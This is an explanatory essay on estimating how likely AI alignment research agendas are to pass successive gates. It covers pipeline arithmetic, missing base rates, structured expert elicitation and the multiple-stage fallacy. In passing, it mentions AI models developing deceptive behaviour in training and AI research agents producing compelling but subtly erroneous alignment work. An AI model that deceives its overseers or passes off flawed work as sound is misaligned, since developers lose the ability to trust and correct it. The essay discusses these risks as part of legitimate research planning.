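# Estimating stage transition probabilities for AI alignment research without historical base rates

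## What a pipeline model needs and why alignment research cannot supply it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of the work happens in agendas, which are sustained lines of research with a shared method or aim. For example, interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and scalable oversight researchers look for ways people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. People who fund or plan this work want to know how likely an agenda is to produce a method that developers use, and how many agendas it would take to be fairly sure of one success.

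A pipeline model answers both questions by splitting the research into stages. Each successful stage ends at a gate, an event that an outside observer could check. An agenda's transition probability is its chance of passing the next gate, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. Where there are many past projects, an analyst can take this number from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that succeeded. Drug developers do this by counting how many compounds pass each phase of trials. Alignment research has no such base rates, so an analyst has to fall back on expert judgement, rates from other sciences, or a prior, which is a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence in question.

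### Four gates

An agenda might have four gates: the method works in a small experiment, it works on a frontier-scale model (one about as capable as the best of its day), it survives independent adversarial testing (people outside the team try to break it), and a developer uses it in a released model. Suppose the transition probabilities are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. These values are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones.

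The chance of passing every gate, the path probability *P*, is their product:

*P* = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.036

Out of a thousand such agendas, 600 would pass the first gate, 240 the second, 72 the third and 36 the last. The gates are surely related, since a method that works well in a small experiment probably has better odds at scale, but the probabilities can still be multiplied because each is conditional on passing the earlier gates. The 0.3 is the chance that a method that has worked at frontier scale survives adversarial testing. This is likely to be higher than the chance for an alignment idea picked at random, so using the random idea's chance instead would make the path probability too low.

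Now suppose a funder backs *N* agendas, each with path probability *P*, and their fates are independent. All of them fail with probability (1 − *P*)^*N*. For a 90% chance of at least one success, that quantity has to fall to 0.1, so

*N* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *P*)

With *P* = 0.036, the formula gives 62.8, which rounds up to a portfolio of 63 agendas. For small *P*, the answer is close to 2.3/*P*, so halving the path probability roughly doubles the number of agendas.

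The same path probability, *P*, also gives the expected time to success when attempts follow one another. A team that starts a fresh agenda after each failure needs on average 1/*P*, or about 28, attempts. Suppose every stage lasts a year, which is another invented figure. Every attempt goes through the first stage, 60% enter the second, 24% the third and 7.2% the fourth, so the average attempt lasts 1 + 0.6 + 0.24 + 0.072 = 1.9 years. Dividing by *P* gives an expected wait of 53 years. A 90% chance of success takes the same 63 attempts as before, which would last roughly 120 years in sequence.

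These results move a great deal when the inputs move a little.

| Transition probabilities | Path probability | Agendas for a 90% chance | Expected years, one attempt after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each a quarter higher (0.75, 0.5, 0.375, 0.625) | 8.8% | 26 | 26 |
| As given (0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5) | 3.6% | 63 | 53 |
| Each a quarter lower (0.45, 0.3, 0.225, 0.375) | 1.1% | 201 | 142 |

An error of a quarter is reasonable when estimating the chance of a research result, but the errors multiply if an analyst is too hopeful or too gloomy at all four gates. The estimated chance of passing all four is then off by a factor of 2.44 (1.25 to the fourth power) or 0.32 (0.75 to the fourth power), so the portfolio size varies nearly eightfold. The wait varies somewhat less, because agendas with better odds run longer before they stop. An error at a single gate matters far less. For example, raising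 only the 0.3 to 0.375 reduces the portfolio from 63 to 51.

The portfolio figure also depends heavily on the agendas succeeding or failing independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider the similar case of several safety techniques protecting one system. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, but one in ten when they are perfectly correlated. By the same reasoning, 63 perfectly correlated agendas have a 3.6% chance of producing a success, the same as a single agenda.

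Dung and Mai then checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including a sudden jump in capabilities and deceptive behaviour that emerges early in training. Three techniques that fit easily into current practice share almost all their weak points. These are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs; a variant in which another AI system does the rating; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The analysis is theoretical, Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and it covers techniques in use rather than research projects. But a condition that defeats a technique in use should also show up at the third gate if the testers are competent, so sixty-three is better read as a minimum.

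### Why the base rates are missing

The field is small. Arb Research's review of technical AI safety for the year to 30 November 2025 sorted the work into about 70 agendas, barely more than the portfolio in the middle row of the table and about a third of the one in the bottom row. Even if all 70 had finished, there would be the least data on the late gates. With the illustrative values, about 42 agendas would reach the second gate, 17 the third and 5 the fourth. If three of those five passed, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from 23% to 88%.

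The count of 70 also depends on how the reviewers divided the field. Arb Research describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans papers and organisations in "a messy many-to-many relation". Agendas range from the tightly run Circuits programme at the AI developer Anthropic to "iterative alignment", a leaderless body of work on adjusting models by optimising their outputs, which the reviewers estimate has more than 500 full-time staff. The reviewers split and merged agendas as they went and describe the taxonomy as specific to that year. Splitting one successful agenda into three would change the success rate even if the research stayed the same.

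The review's "Graveyard" of inactive agendas is hard to use as a record of failure, because an agenda can go quiet when its method fails, when its money runs out, or when a neighbouring agenda absorbs its ideas. The reviewers also relied on public information and admit that they mostly capture work that is already legible enough to publish. An analyst needs data on ideas that failed in a first small experiment to estimate the first gate, but those ideas are the least likely to be recorded.

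Most agendas are also unfinished. Two well-known proposals date from 2018: debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the result. Seven years later, Dung and Mai knew of no state-of-the-art system trained with either. It would be premature to count the two as failures, but leaving them out biases the rate towards research that finishes quickly.

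The outcomes of a few agendas are at least partly known. RLHF, for example, has passed the fourth gate, since many developers use it by default. But it probably never passed the third. Dung and Mai cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that no current method "can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". Developers adopted RLHF partly because it also makes models more useful. An agenda can therefore skip a gate and still reach the end, so a sequence of conditional probabilities does not describe the path RLHF took.

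### Disagreement about what counts as a pass

Even with many finished agendas, someone would have to decide which ones had succeeded. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a working demonstration is enough for most technologies, but alignment researchers have to show that an unacceptable failure will not occur. No finite set of tests can establish that for a system with practically unlimited inputs. Navaie also explains that the field cannot simply adopt a numerical target like aviation's, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, because alignment lacks base-rate data, a manageable list of failure modes and systems that stay the same over time.

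In practice researchers use benchmarks, so a benchmark score would be the natural evidence at the first two gates. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of ten known failures, notes that its measurements are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment and that its experiments did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to record a pass on such results or wait for the missing test.

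Some passes will be mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a future in which AI agents do much of the alignment research. It distinguishes the case where the agents find no solution, and people know it, from the case where their work looks compelling but contains critical errors that nobody spots. In the second case people are confident that they have succeeded, and a table of outcomes would count the agenda as a success. The warning is about automated research, but undetected errors in any alignment research push the recorded success rate above the true one, by an amount that nobody can calculate from the record alone.

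Independent testing at the third gate is meant to catch such errors, but there is little sign of it in the literature. Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, and Navaie's 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a test extends to 27.8%. The count would also miss outside tests done after publication. But even if a quarter of papers are tested, the other three quarters have no outcome at the third gate, and a pass rate computed from the tested papers describes only work that somebody thought worth testing.

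### Moving goals and moving models

Researchers also change their goals. Anthropic (2026) publishes a roadmap of dated safety goals, which resembles a public list of gates, and describes it as "subject to change". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports how two of them ended. One was to build an internal method that would match the combined efforts of the company's bug bounty participants in finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic had stated "moderate confidence" in reaching it by January 2027. In October 2026 the company reported that its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic assessed its own result, but this is about as clear a pass as one could hope for.

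The other goal concerned alignment and was due on 1 October 2026. Anthropic reworded part of it in July and retired it on 19 October. By then the company had kept its public statement of Claude's intended values up to date and had made interpretability part of its alignment assessments. It had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than planned. It had also run a new check on its training data, which caught nothing the existing reviews had missed, and had stopped running it routinely. An analyst could count this goal as a pass, count it as a failure or drop it from the sample. Together with the red-teaming goal, that would give a success rate of two in two, one in two or one in one, respectively.

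The same trouble arises with whole agendas. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet strongly on something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that its team had turned from reverse-engineering models to more immediate problems, partly because it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of how neural networks work to research likely to help within about 18 months. Yet *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports "plenty of progress" on the original aim and disputes that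 it is dead. Researchers who know the work well disagree about whether it is failing, and Amodei's 2027 deadline has not yet passed.

The second gate, "works on a frontier-scale model", also refers to a different event now than it did in 2023, because the models have changed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A method that catches misbehaviour by reading the written reasoning could therefore have passed the gate on an earlier model but fail on this one. Google DeepMind found that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Even a perfect record of which methods worked on 2023 models would not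 establish how often methods will work on 2027 models.

### Chance, and uncertainty about the chances

Without a base rate, the analyst does not know whether the third transition probability is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5. This uncertainty about the probability's value is called parameter uncertainty, and it differs from the chance that remains once the value is fixed. Even if the probability were known to be exactly 0.3, nobody could say whether a particular agenda would survive adversarial testing, but about 30% of a large number of agendas would.

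The difference hardly matters for a single agenda. If the analyst thinks the top and bottom rows of the table are equally likely to be true, the path probability is either 8.8% or 1.1%, and the agenda's chance of success is the average, 5.0%. This is higher than the 3.6% in the middle row.

This uncertainty matters a lot for a portfolio. With 63 agendas, the chance of at least one success is 99.7% if the hopeful row is true and 51% if the gloomy row is true. The average is about 76%, well short of the 90% predicted by the formula, even though the average path probability has gone up. Getting back to 90% takes 141 agendas. Backing more agendas evens out their individual luck, but an error in the shared odds affects all of them, and only evidence about the gates can reduce it. The analyst therefore needs a distribution over each gate's transition probability, with a width that reflects how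 little anyone knows.

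## Asking an expert for a transition probability

One way to get such a distribution is to ask somebody who does the research. A casual question ("what are the odds that this works at scale?") tends to get a poor answer, because the reply depends on the wording, the examples that come to mind and any number the interviewer mentions. Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining a probability distribution from an expert while limiting these effects. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) explains a widely used version, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). In a full SHELF session, several experts make private judgements before a group discussion, but an analyst can equally well collect private judgements from one person.

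Suppose the analyst wants the transition probability at the second gate of the running example (success on a frontier-scale model), which had the illustrative value 0.4.

### Before the interview

The analyst first compiles an evidence dossier, a single document of the most relevant evidence, and the expert adds whatever is missing. People judge an event more probable when they can easily recall examples of it, and experts lean towards recent evidence and evidence they helped to produce. Keeping the dossier open during the interview reminds the expert of the other evidence. For the second gate, the dossier might list every method tried at both small and large scale, with the results. The analyst has to ask for unpublished failures too, or the dossier will make the gate look easier to pass than it is.

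Experts then train on an unrelated question, because most researchers have never had to state a median or a quartile for their own beliefs. Written instructions are not a reliable substitute for this practice. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a remote form of elicitation, it emailed detailed instructions, and O'Hagan reports that the answers showed the experts had either not read them or not fully understood them.

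The people who know an agenda best usually work on it, and their funding may depend on its prospects. SHELF's forms therefore record conflicts of interest along with the experts' training and judgements, so that readers can decide how far to trust the result. Choosing experts from outside the agenda only partly helps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the whole field.

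### Wording the question

Before giving any numbers, the expert has to agree to a precise definition of the quantity. For a transition probability, the definition needs an observable gate, a deadline, a budget and an assumption about how much of the research AI systems will do. An analyst might word the question for the second gate like this:

> Imagine 100 alignment agendas whose method has already worked in a small published experiment. Each team then has two years and $5 million. AI systems do the same share of the research as they do at leading developers today, and do it equally well. In how many of the 100 will the method at least halve the target misbehaviour in one of the ten most capable models of the day, as measured by a test chosen in advance?

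The figures are invented, and halving the misbehaviour is an arbitrary threshold. But without a threshold, each expert would decide privately what "works" means, and the analyst could not tell whether they disagreed about the research or about the word. The deadline matters because without one an agenda can never be said to have failed, since somebody may always return to it. The budget matters because an expert who pictures two doctoral students will give a different number from one who pictures a team of thirty, even if they agree about how hard the problem is.

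The assumption about AI labour is less familiar, but it may matter most in this field. In 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers thought that models that could automate much of AI research and development were plausibly a couple of years away. If one expert expects that and another does not, their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to the agenda. Expectations vary widely. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors gave probabilities from 10% or less to 95% that an AI agent would produce a good paper. An analyst who is unsure how much labour AI systems will supply can ask the question twice, stating a different assumption each time.

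Asking the expert about a hundred imaginary agendas, rather than one, lets them express doubt about their estimate. A single agenda either passes or fails, so the expert could give only one probability for it. For a cohort, the expert can give a range for the proportion that passes. Chance variation among a hundred agendas adds very little to that range. If the expert's doubt about the underlying rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, chance raises the total standard deviation to 20.5. With a cohort of five, the total would be 28.

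A hypothetical cohort of 100 such agendas has the drawback that nobody will ever observe it, since the whole field has about 70. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) recommends asking about observable quantities. The cohort only partly meets that standard, in that each agenda's result would be observable. Bojke and colleagues also found that almost none of the choices in existing elicitation guidelines had empirical evidence behind them, so the analyst has to rely on argument to decide whether to use a hypothetical cohort.

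Even a precise question can be framed in several ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that different framings have produced substantially different answers in surveys of AI experts. A simple check is to ask the expert later how many of the 100 would fail. If the two answers do not add up to 100, the expert needs to reconsider them.

### Range, median and quartiles

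In SHELF, the expert first writes down a plausible range rather than a best guess. The range has a lower and an upper bound, and the expert should be very surprised if the true value fell outside them. Suppose the expert answers 5 and 80. The interviewer then asks the expert to imagine a report that 85 of the 100 agendas passed. The upper bound can stay if the expert thinks the test must have been faulty, but it should move if the expert can think of a believable reason for the result.

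Asking for the extremes first helps guard against overconfidence. In some studies, people gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the right answer, but as few as 65% of the ranges did. One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust too little. O'Hagan demonstrated this by asking about 180 people on his courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average for both. An interviewer who opens with "would you say about 40%?" will probably pull the expert's answer towards 40%.

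The expert next gives a median, the value that the true number is equally likely to fall above or below, and then splits each half the same way to get the quartiles. Answers of 24, 39 and 54 out of 100 mean that the expert thinks the true number is equally likely to be below 24, between 24 and 39, between 39 and 54, or above 54. All the numbers come from the expert, and the anchoring effects of the two bounds should roughly cancel because they pull the median in opposite directions. SHELF also allows tertiles, which divide the possibilities into three equally likely ranges.

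O'Hagan advises against relying on a 95% interval, although many researchers would find one more natural because they use them in papers. He illustrated why with an exercise about a taxi journey that should take 33 minutes. Some participants first gave a time they were 95% sure the journey would not exceed, and others first gave one they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. People seem to treat both phrases as meaning "very likely", so the analyst cannot know what probability the bounds represent. This was a single small sample, as O'Hagan admits, but the result fits the wider evidence that people judge small probabilities badly.

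In the roulette method, another option, the interviewer divides the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert spreads counters over them in proportion to their probability. Experts find this easy, but they are tempted to arrange the counters in a nice shape. They also tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see. When O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics, those who saw a single category for "less than 60" gave it an average probability of 7.7%. Those who saw the same range split into two categories gave them a total of 10.4%. The sample was again small, though the result matches an older experiment on reasons why a car might not start. SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles.

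### Turning three numbers into a distribution

A pipeline model needs a whole distribution, and the expert has supplied only three points on it. For a probability, analysts usually choose a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its density at *p* is proportional to

*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The software tries different values of *a* and *b* until the curve comes as close as possible to the expert's statements. For quartiles of 0.24, 0.39 and 0.54, the result is very nearly Beta(2, 3):

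| Pass rate | Chance of a lower rate, according to the expert | Chance of a lower rate under Beta(2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 25% | 24.5% |
| 0.39 | 50% | 50.7% |
| 0.54 | 75% | 74.5% |

The mean is 2/5, which matches the illustrative 0.4. The sum *a* + *b* is the distribution's pseudo-count, the number of imaginary observations it represents. Beta(2, 3) has a pseudo-count of five, as though the expert had watched five agendas reach the gate and two of them pass. Quartiles that are closer together give a larger pseudo-count. Quartiles of about 0.34 and 0.46 around the same mean would represent roughly 29 agendas, which should prompt the interviewer to ask where so much experience came from.

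A beta distribution has two parameters, so it cannot match three quartiles exactly. In an example from SHELF's introductory guide, the expert's quartiles are 25, 30 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The fitted beta distribution gives a 28.3% chance of a value below 25, compared with the expert's 25%. The analyst and the expert have to decide together whether such a gap matters.

The last step is therefore feedback, in which the analyst tells the expert what the fitted curve implies beyond what the expert stated. For example, Beta(2, 3) implies a 5% chance that fewer than 10 of the 100 agendas would pass and a 5% chance that more than 75 would. If either figure seems absurd to the expert, they can change the quartiles, and the analyst fits the curve again. Feedback catches numbers that misrepresent what the expert believes, though it cannot show that the expert is right about the research.

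### When a stage has several exits

An agenda can pass a stage, fail it, or stop because of a lack of money or a merger before anyone learns whether the method works. If the analyst wants to separate these outcomes, the expert has to give a proportion for each, and the proportions have to add up to one.

The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to stages with more than two exits. It has one parameter for each exit, and each parameter is again a number of imaginary observations. If the second stage has three exits (the method passes, the method fails, or the work stops for some other reason), a Dirichlet(2, 2, 1) distribution represents five imaginary agendas, of which two passed, two failed and one stopped. The probability of passing still has a Beta(2, 3) distribution, with a mean of 0.4. Among agendas that finish the test, the pass rate has a Beta(2, 2) distribution, with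 a mean of 0.5. A funder who could guarantee that no team ran out of money or merged would use 0.5, assuming that the stopped agendas would have passed as often as the rest.

SHELF's *Eliciting a Dirichlet Distribution* works through a real case in which an expert judged the outcomes for children in intensive care who had severe pneumococcal infections and received a new antibiotic. The expert gave medians of 55% for good recovery, 30% for survival with lasting effects and 15% for death. The analyst fitted a beta distribution to each outcome separately. The means added up to 1.004 and needed only a small adjustment, but the pseudo-counts were 45.3, 20.9 and 29.0, and a Dirichlet distribution has only one pseudo-count for all its outcomes. The software's best compromise was 30.4, which made the expert look less sure about good recovery and surer about lasting effects than the original answers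 implied. A more cautious analyst could use the smallest of the three fitted pseudo-counts, 20.9.

An alignment researcher could easily know much more about one exit than another. Someone who has managed research grants may have a firm idea of how often teams run out of money but little idea of how often methods still work at scale. A single Dirichlet distribution would not fully represent that difference in certainty.

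### Why every question must be conditional

The example question is limited to agendas "whose method has already worked in a small published experiment". Leaving out that clause can badly distort the estimate. Suppose half of all agendas are easy, with a 0.8 chance of passing each of four gates, and half are hard, with a 0.2 chance at each. Nobody can tell in advance which are which. For an agenda picked at random, the chance of passing any particular gate is 0.5, so an expert who ignores the earlier gates answers 0.5 four times. Multiplying those answers gives a 6.25% chance of passing all four gates, when the correct figure is about 20.6%.

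The true path probability is the average for the two kinds:

*P* = ½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ = 0.2056

or 20.56%, more than three times as high. The first answer goes wrong because most hard agendas drop out early, so the agendas that reach the later gates are nearly all easy.

| Gate | Share of arriving agendas that are easy | Transition probability | Unconditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
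| 2 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| All four | | 20.56% | 6.25% |

If each agenda is easy or hard independently of the others, the mistake raises the estimated number of agendas needed for a 90% chance of at least one success from about 10 to about 36.

Conditional questions are harder to answer because the expert has to imagine that something uncertain has already happened and then judge what else would be true. O'Hagan knows of essentially no research on which forms of such questions people understand best. One way to avoid the difficulty is to ask about simpler quantities and calculate the one of interest from them, which he calls elaboration. Here the analyst could ask what share of agendas are easy and how often each kind passes a gate, and then calculate the third column of the table. This helps only if the expert thinks in terms of such kinds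 and can say what separates them.

The conditional clause also does not account for dependence between the expert's errors at different gates. An expert who is too hopeful about the second gate is probably too hopeful about the third, and these errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied. To capture this dependence, an interviewer using SHELF asks for a concordance probability, the chance that two uncertain quantities both lie above the expert's medians or both lie below them. A value of 0.5 means that learning one rate would not change the expert's estimate of the other. In the Gaussian copula, SHELF's usual model for linking distributions, a concordance probability *c* corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(*c* − ½)), so an answer of 0.7 gives a correlation of about 0.59. With three or more gates, the answers may contradict one another, and the interviewer then has to help the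 expert reconcile them.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think conditional wording is far from enough. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people should not estimate probabilities by listing stages and multiplying at all, a practice he called the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each at most a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By late March Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

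Yudkowsky blamed several errors. Forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities, as in the example of easy and hard agendas. Even those who know not to do this update too little when they imagine the earlier successes, compared with how much they would update if they saw them happen. In the last table, if an expert moves only halfway from 0.50 towards the correct transition probability at each later gate, the product is 12% instead of 20.56%.

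Forecasters also overlook other routes to the same result. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth stage. In alignment, RLHF seems to have skipped the third gate. A path probability therefore understates the chance that developers will adopt a method.

Finally, people prefer to give middling probabilities, so a sceptic can always lower the overall estimate by adding stages. Yudkowsky concluded that "you can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero" this way. In the running example, the analyst could split each of the four gates into two without any change in the research. If the expert gave both halves the original figure, the path probability would fall from 3.6% to 0.13%, and the portfolio would grow from 63 agendas to about 1,800.

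Jeff Kaufman had estimated the odds that cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope of reviving them, will work. Yudkowsky held up this estimate as an especially bad case, and Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional all along and that he had found no alternative route worth counting. He conceded that imagining several successes in a row is very hard, which is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. But he thought the method still beats guessing the overall probability directly, because it makes people think through the steps and counters their habit of planning as if nothing will go wrong. He added that businesses routinely use it to estimate what share of visitors will buy something, with fairly good results.

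Those businesses can measure each step and an alignment analyst cannot, so the comparison is less useful than it seems. Kaufman's request for more examples is a stronger point. Silver's Trump forecast is a single case, which Yudkowsky picked after it had gone wrong. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in the discussion that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time, though that is also only an anecdote.

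Joe Carlsmith met the same objection after breaking the risk of an AI catastrophe into a chain of premises. In a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it depends on. He also added an appendix restating the argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative forms. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objected that listing the steps to catastrophe may produce lower estimates of the risk than asking what it would take to reach safety. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. An analyst who lists five independent routes to success and cautiously gives each a 30% chance gets an 83% chance that at least one works.

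A pipeline multiplies the probabilities of passing each gate, so cautious answers compound and make alignment research look less promising than the expert believes. The interviewer can test for this by splitting a gate in two. If the probability of surviving adversarial testing is 0.3, then the probability of surviving the first half and the probability of surviving the second half, given the first, should multiply to about 0.3, for instance 0.55 each. An expert who answers 0.4 for both has roughly halved the estimate. The interviewer can also ask, before discussing stages, how many of 100 new agendas would pass all four gates. If the direct answer is 15 and the product is 3.6%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, and the expert has to find out which.

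### An example from medicine

Doctors have used expert elicitation to fill a very similar gap. *Expert elicitation of multinomial probabilities for decision analytic modelling*, by Wilson, Usher-Smith and colleagues, uses it to estimate how fast undiagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer, moves from one stage to the next, for a model of whether screening is worth its cost. No data existed, because researchers cannot ethically withhold treatment to see what happens.

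Of 39 specialists invited from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, 14 answered. In an online session, each specialist imagined 100 untreated patients at a given stage and estimated how many would be at each possible stage six months later. The medians had to add up to 100. The specialists did this for twelve starting stages, spending about five minutes on each.

The team spent much of its effort designing the questions. Its first plan required 39, so it assumed that all types of melanoma progress at the same rate once they are invasive. It also dropped a plan to ask experts about 1,000 patients over one month, because too few would have progressed in that time and allocating 1,000 patients invited false precision. The team wanted to use tertiles and explain them through betting odds, but the project's steering committee objected to the references to gambling and thought clinicians would not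 know what tertiles were. The study used 95% intervals instead. Wilson and colleagues later acknowledged that this may have made the estimates somewhat less precise, for much the same reason that O'Hagan gives.

The answers differed greatly from the notional 10% chance of progression a year, or about 5% in six months, that earlier models had used. For one early form of the disease, the specialists' combined median was that 81% of patients would still be at the same stage after six months, so about 19% would leave it. The 95% interval for the share remaining ran from 0% to 99%. The specialists were much surer about some other transitions. They gave patients at one of the earliest invasive stages a 1% to 3% chance of jumping to certain advanced stages, with intervals from 0% to 17%.

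Nobody could check these numbers against real patients. They show that the earlier guess was a poor summary of what specialists believed, but the specialists may have been wrong too. Only eight of the 14 thought the method was a valid way to answer the question. One expert would have been more confident estimating over one or two years than over six months. The team meant "dead" to cover only deaths from melanoma but never said so. None of the piloting caught this, and two participants seem to have included deaths from other causes.

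Alignment researchers would answer under worse conditions than the melanoma specialists, who had treated patients, shared an official set of disease stages, and could consult survival curves for diagnosed patients. If those 14 specialists could still misunderstand the term "dead", an analyst should expect alignment researchers to misunderstand a less clear term such as "works on a frontier-scale model".

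### What alignment researchers have told surveys

The closest thing to a broad expert elicitation for alignment is a survey of research priorities. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, including several alignment agendas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part. They chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

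The importance statement was that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million or so over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. The area with the highest promise score was forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, which averaged 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Validating and applying interpretability methods averaged 4.38 and 4.00. Iterated distillation and amplification, a form of the 2018 amplification proposal, averaged 4.00 and 3.22.

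The tractability question can't supply a transition probability, even though it specifies a budget and a deadline, because a degree of agreement has no fixed probability. One person might "agree" at 60% and another only at 90%. An analyst could divide the amplification score of 3.22 by five and get 64%, or place it on a line from 1 to 5 and get 56%. Neither conversion is justified, and using them at all four gates would give path probabilities of 17% and 9.5%, respectively. Even the ranking depends partly on how the scale is numbered. If it ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, work on evaluation methods would move above work on the mechanisms of language-model reasoning.

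The statements also don't specify the transition being estimated. "Significant, measurable advancements" could mean passing a gate or getting closer to one, and the survey did not specify which gates an area had already passed. Importance is the value of a solution, which matters to a funder but is separate from the chance of finding one. Each rating is a single point, so differences between raters show how much they disagree but not how unsure each rater is.

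The survey collected only 546 assessments, about five per area. Many of the ranked areas had between three and nine raters, the most popular had 16, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three. The top importance score of 5.00 came from three people. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the survey as one piece of evidence among many. Its ratings could help an analyst choose which agendas to cover in full interviews, since these take a lot of the experts' time.

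Nobody seems to have published elicited stage probabilities for alignment agendas, though related projects have asked about other things. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts build branching sets of conditional forecasting questions about AI risk rather than research progress. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* polled a panel of 15 alignment researchers on contested statements about the field. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, from a project to map how AI could cause a catastrophe, explains that its model needs experts' probabilities. It also notes that many elicitation projects benefit from concrete questions whose answers arrive soon. An alignment pipeline could have that advantage at its first gate, where a small experiment may take only months.

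## Combining and weighting several experts

An analyst who interviews several researchers gets several estimates for each gate and has to combine them into one for the model. Suppose one expert puts a transition probability at 5% and another at 50%. The analyst can average the two estimates, give more weight to the expert who has shown better judgement on questions with known answers, or ask the two to talk until they agree.

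### Four group procedures

In a Delphi study, experts who never meet each send a coordinator an estimate with reasons. The coordinator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. This is supposed to repeat until they agree, but Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) found in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that researchers have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus. The European Food Safety Authority's version doesn't need a consensus threshold, because it stops after a fixed number of rounds and averages the estimates if they still differ.

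The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a group discussion. Each expert studies the question, makes a private estimate, sees and discusses the others' estimates, and then makes a second private estimate. The analyst averages the second estimates. Experts usually give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. According to Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, this question format produces less overconfident ranges than asking for fixed quantiles.

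SHELF also starts with private judgements, but the group then agrees on a single distribution. A facilitator shows the experts their individual distributions and gets them to explain the differences. If they still disagree, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The expert at 5% can keep their own view and need only accept that an outsider would take both views seriously.

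In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer calibration questions alongside the real ones, and a formula turns their scores into weights. The experts don't need to discuss their answers with each other.

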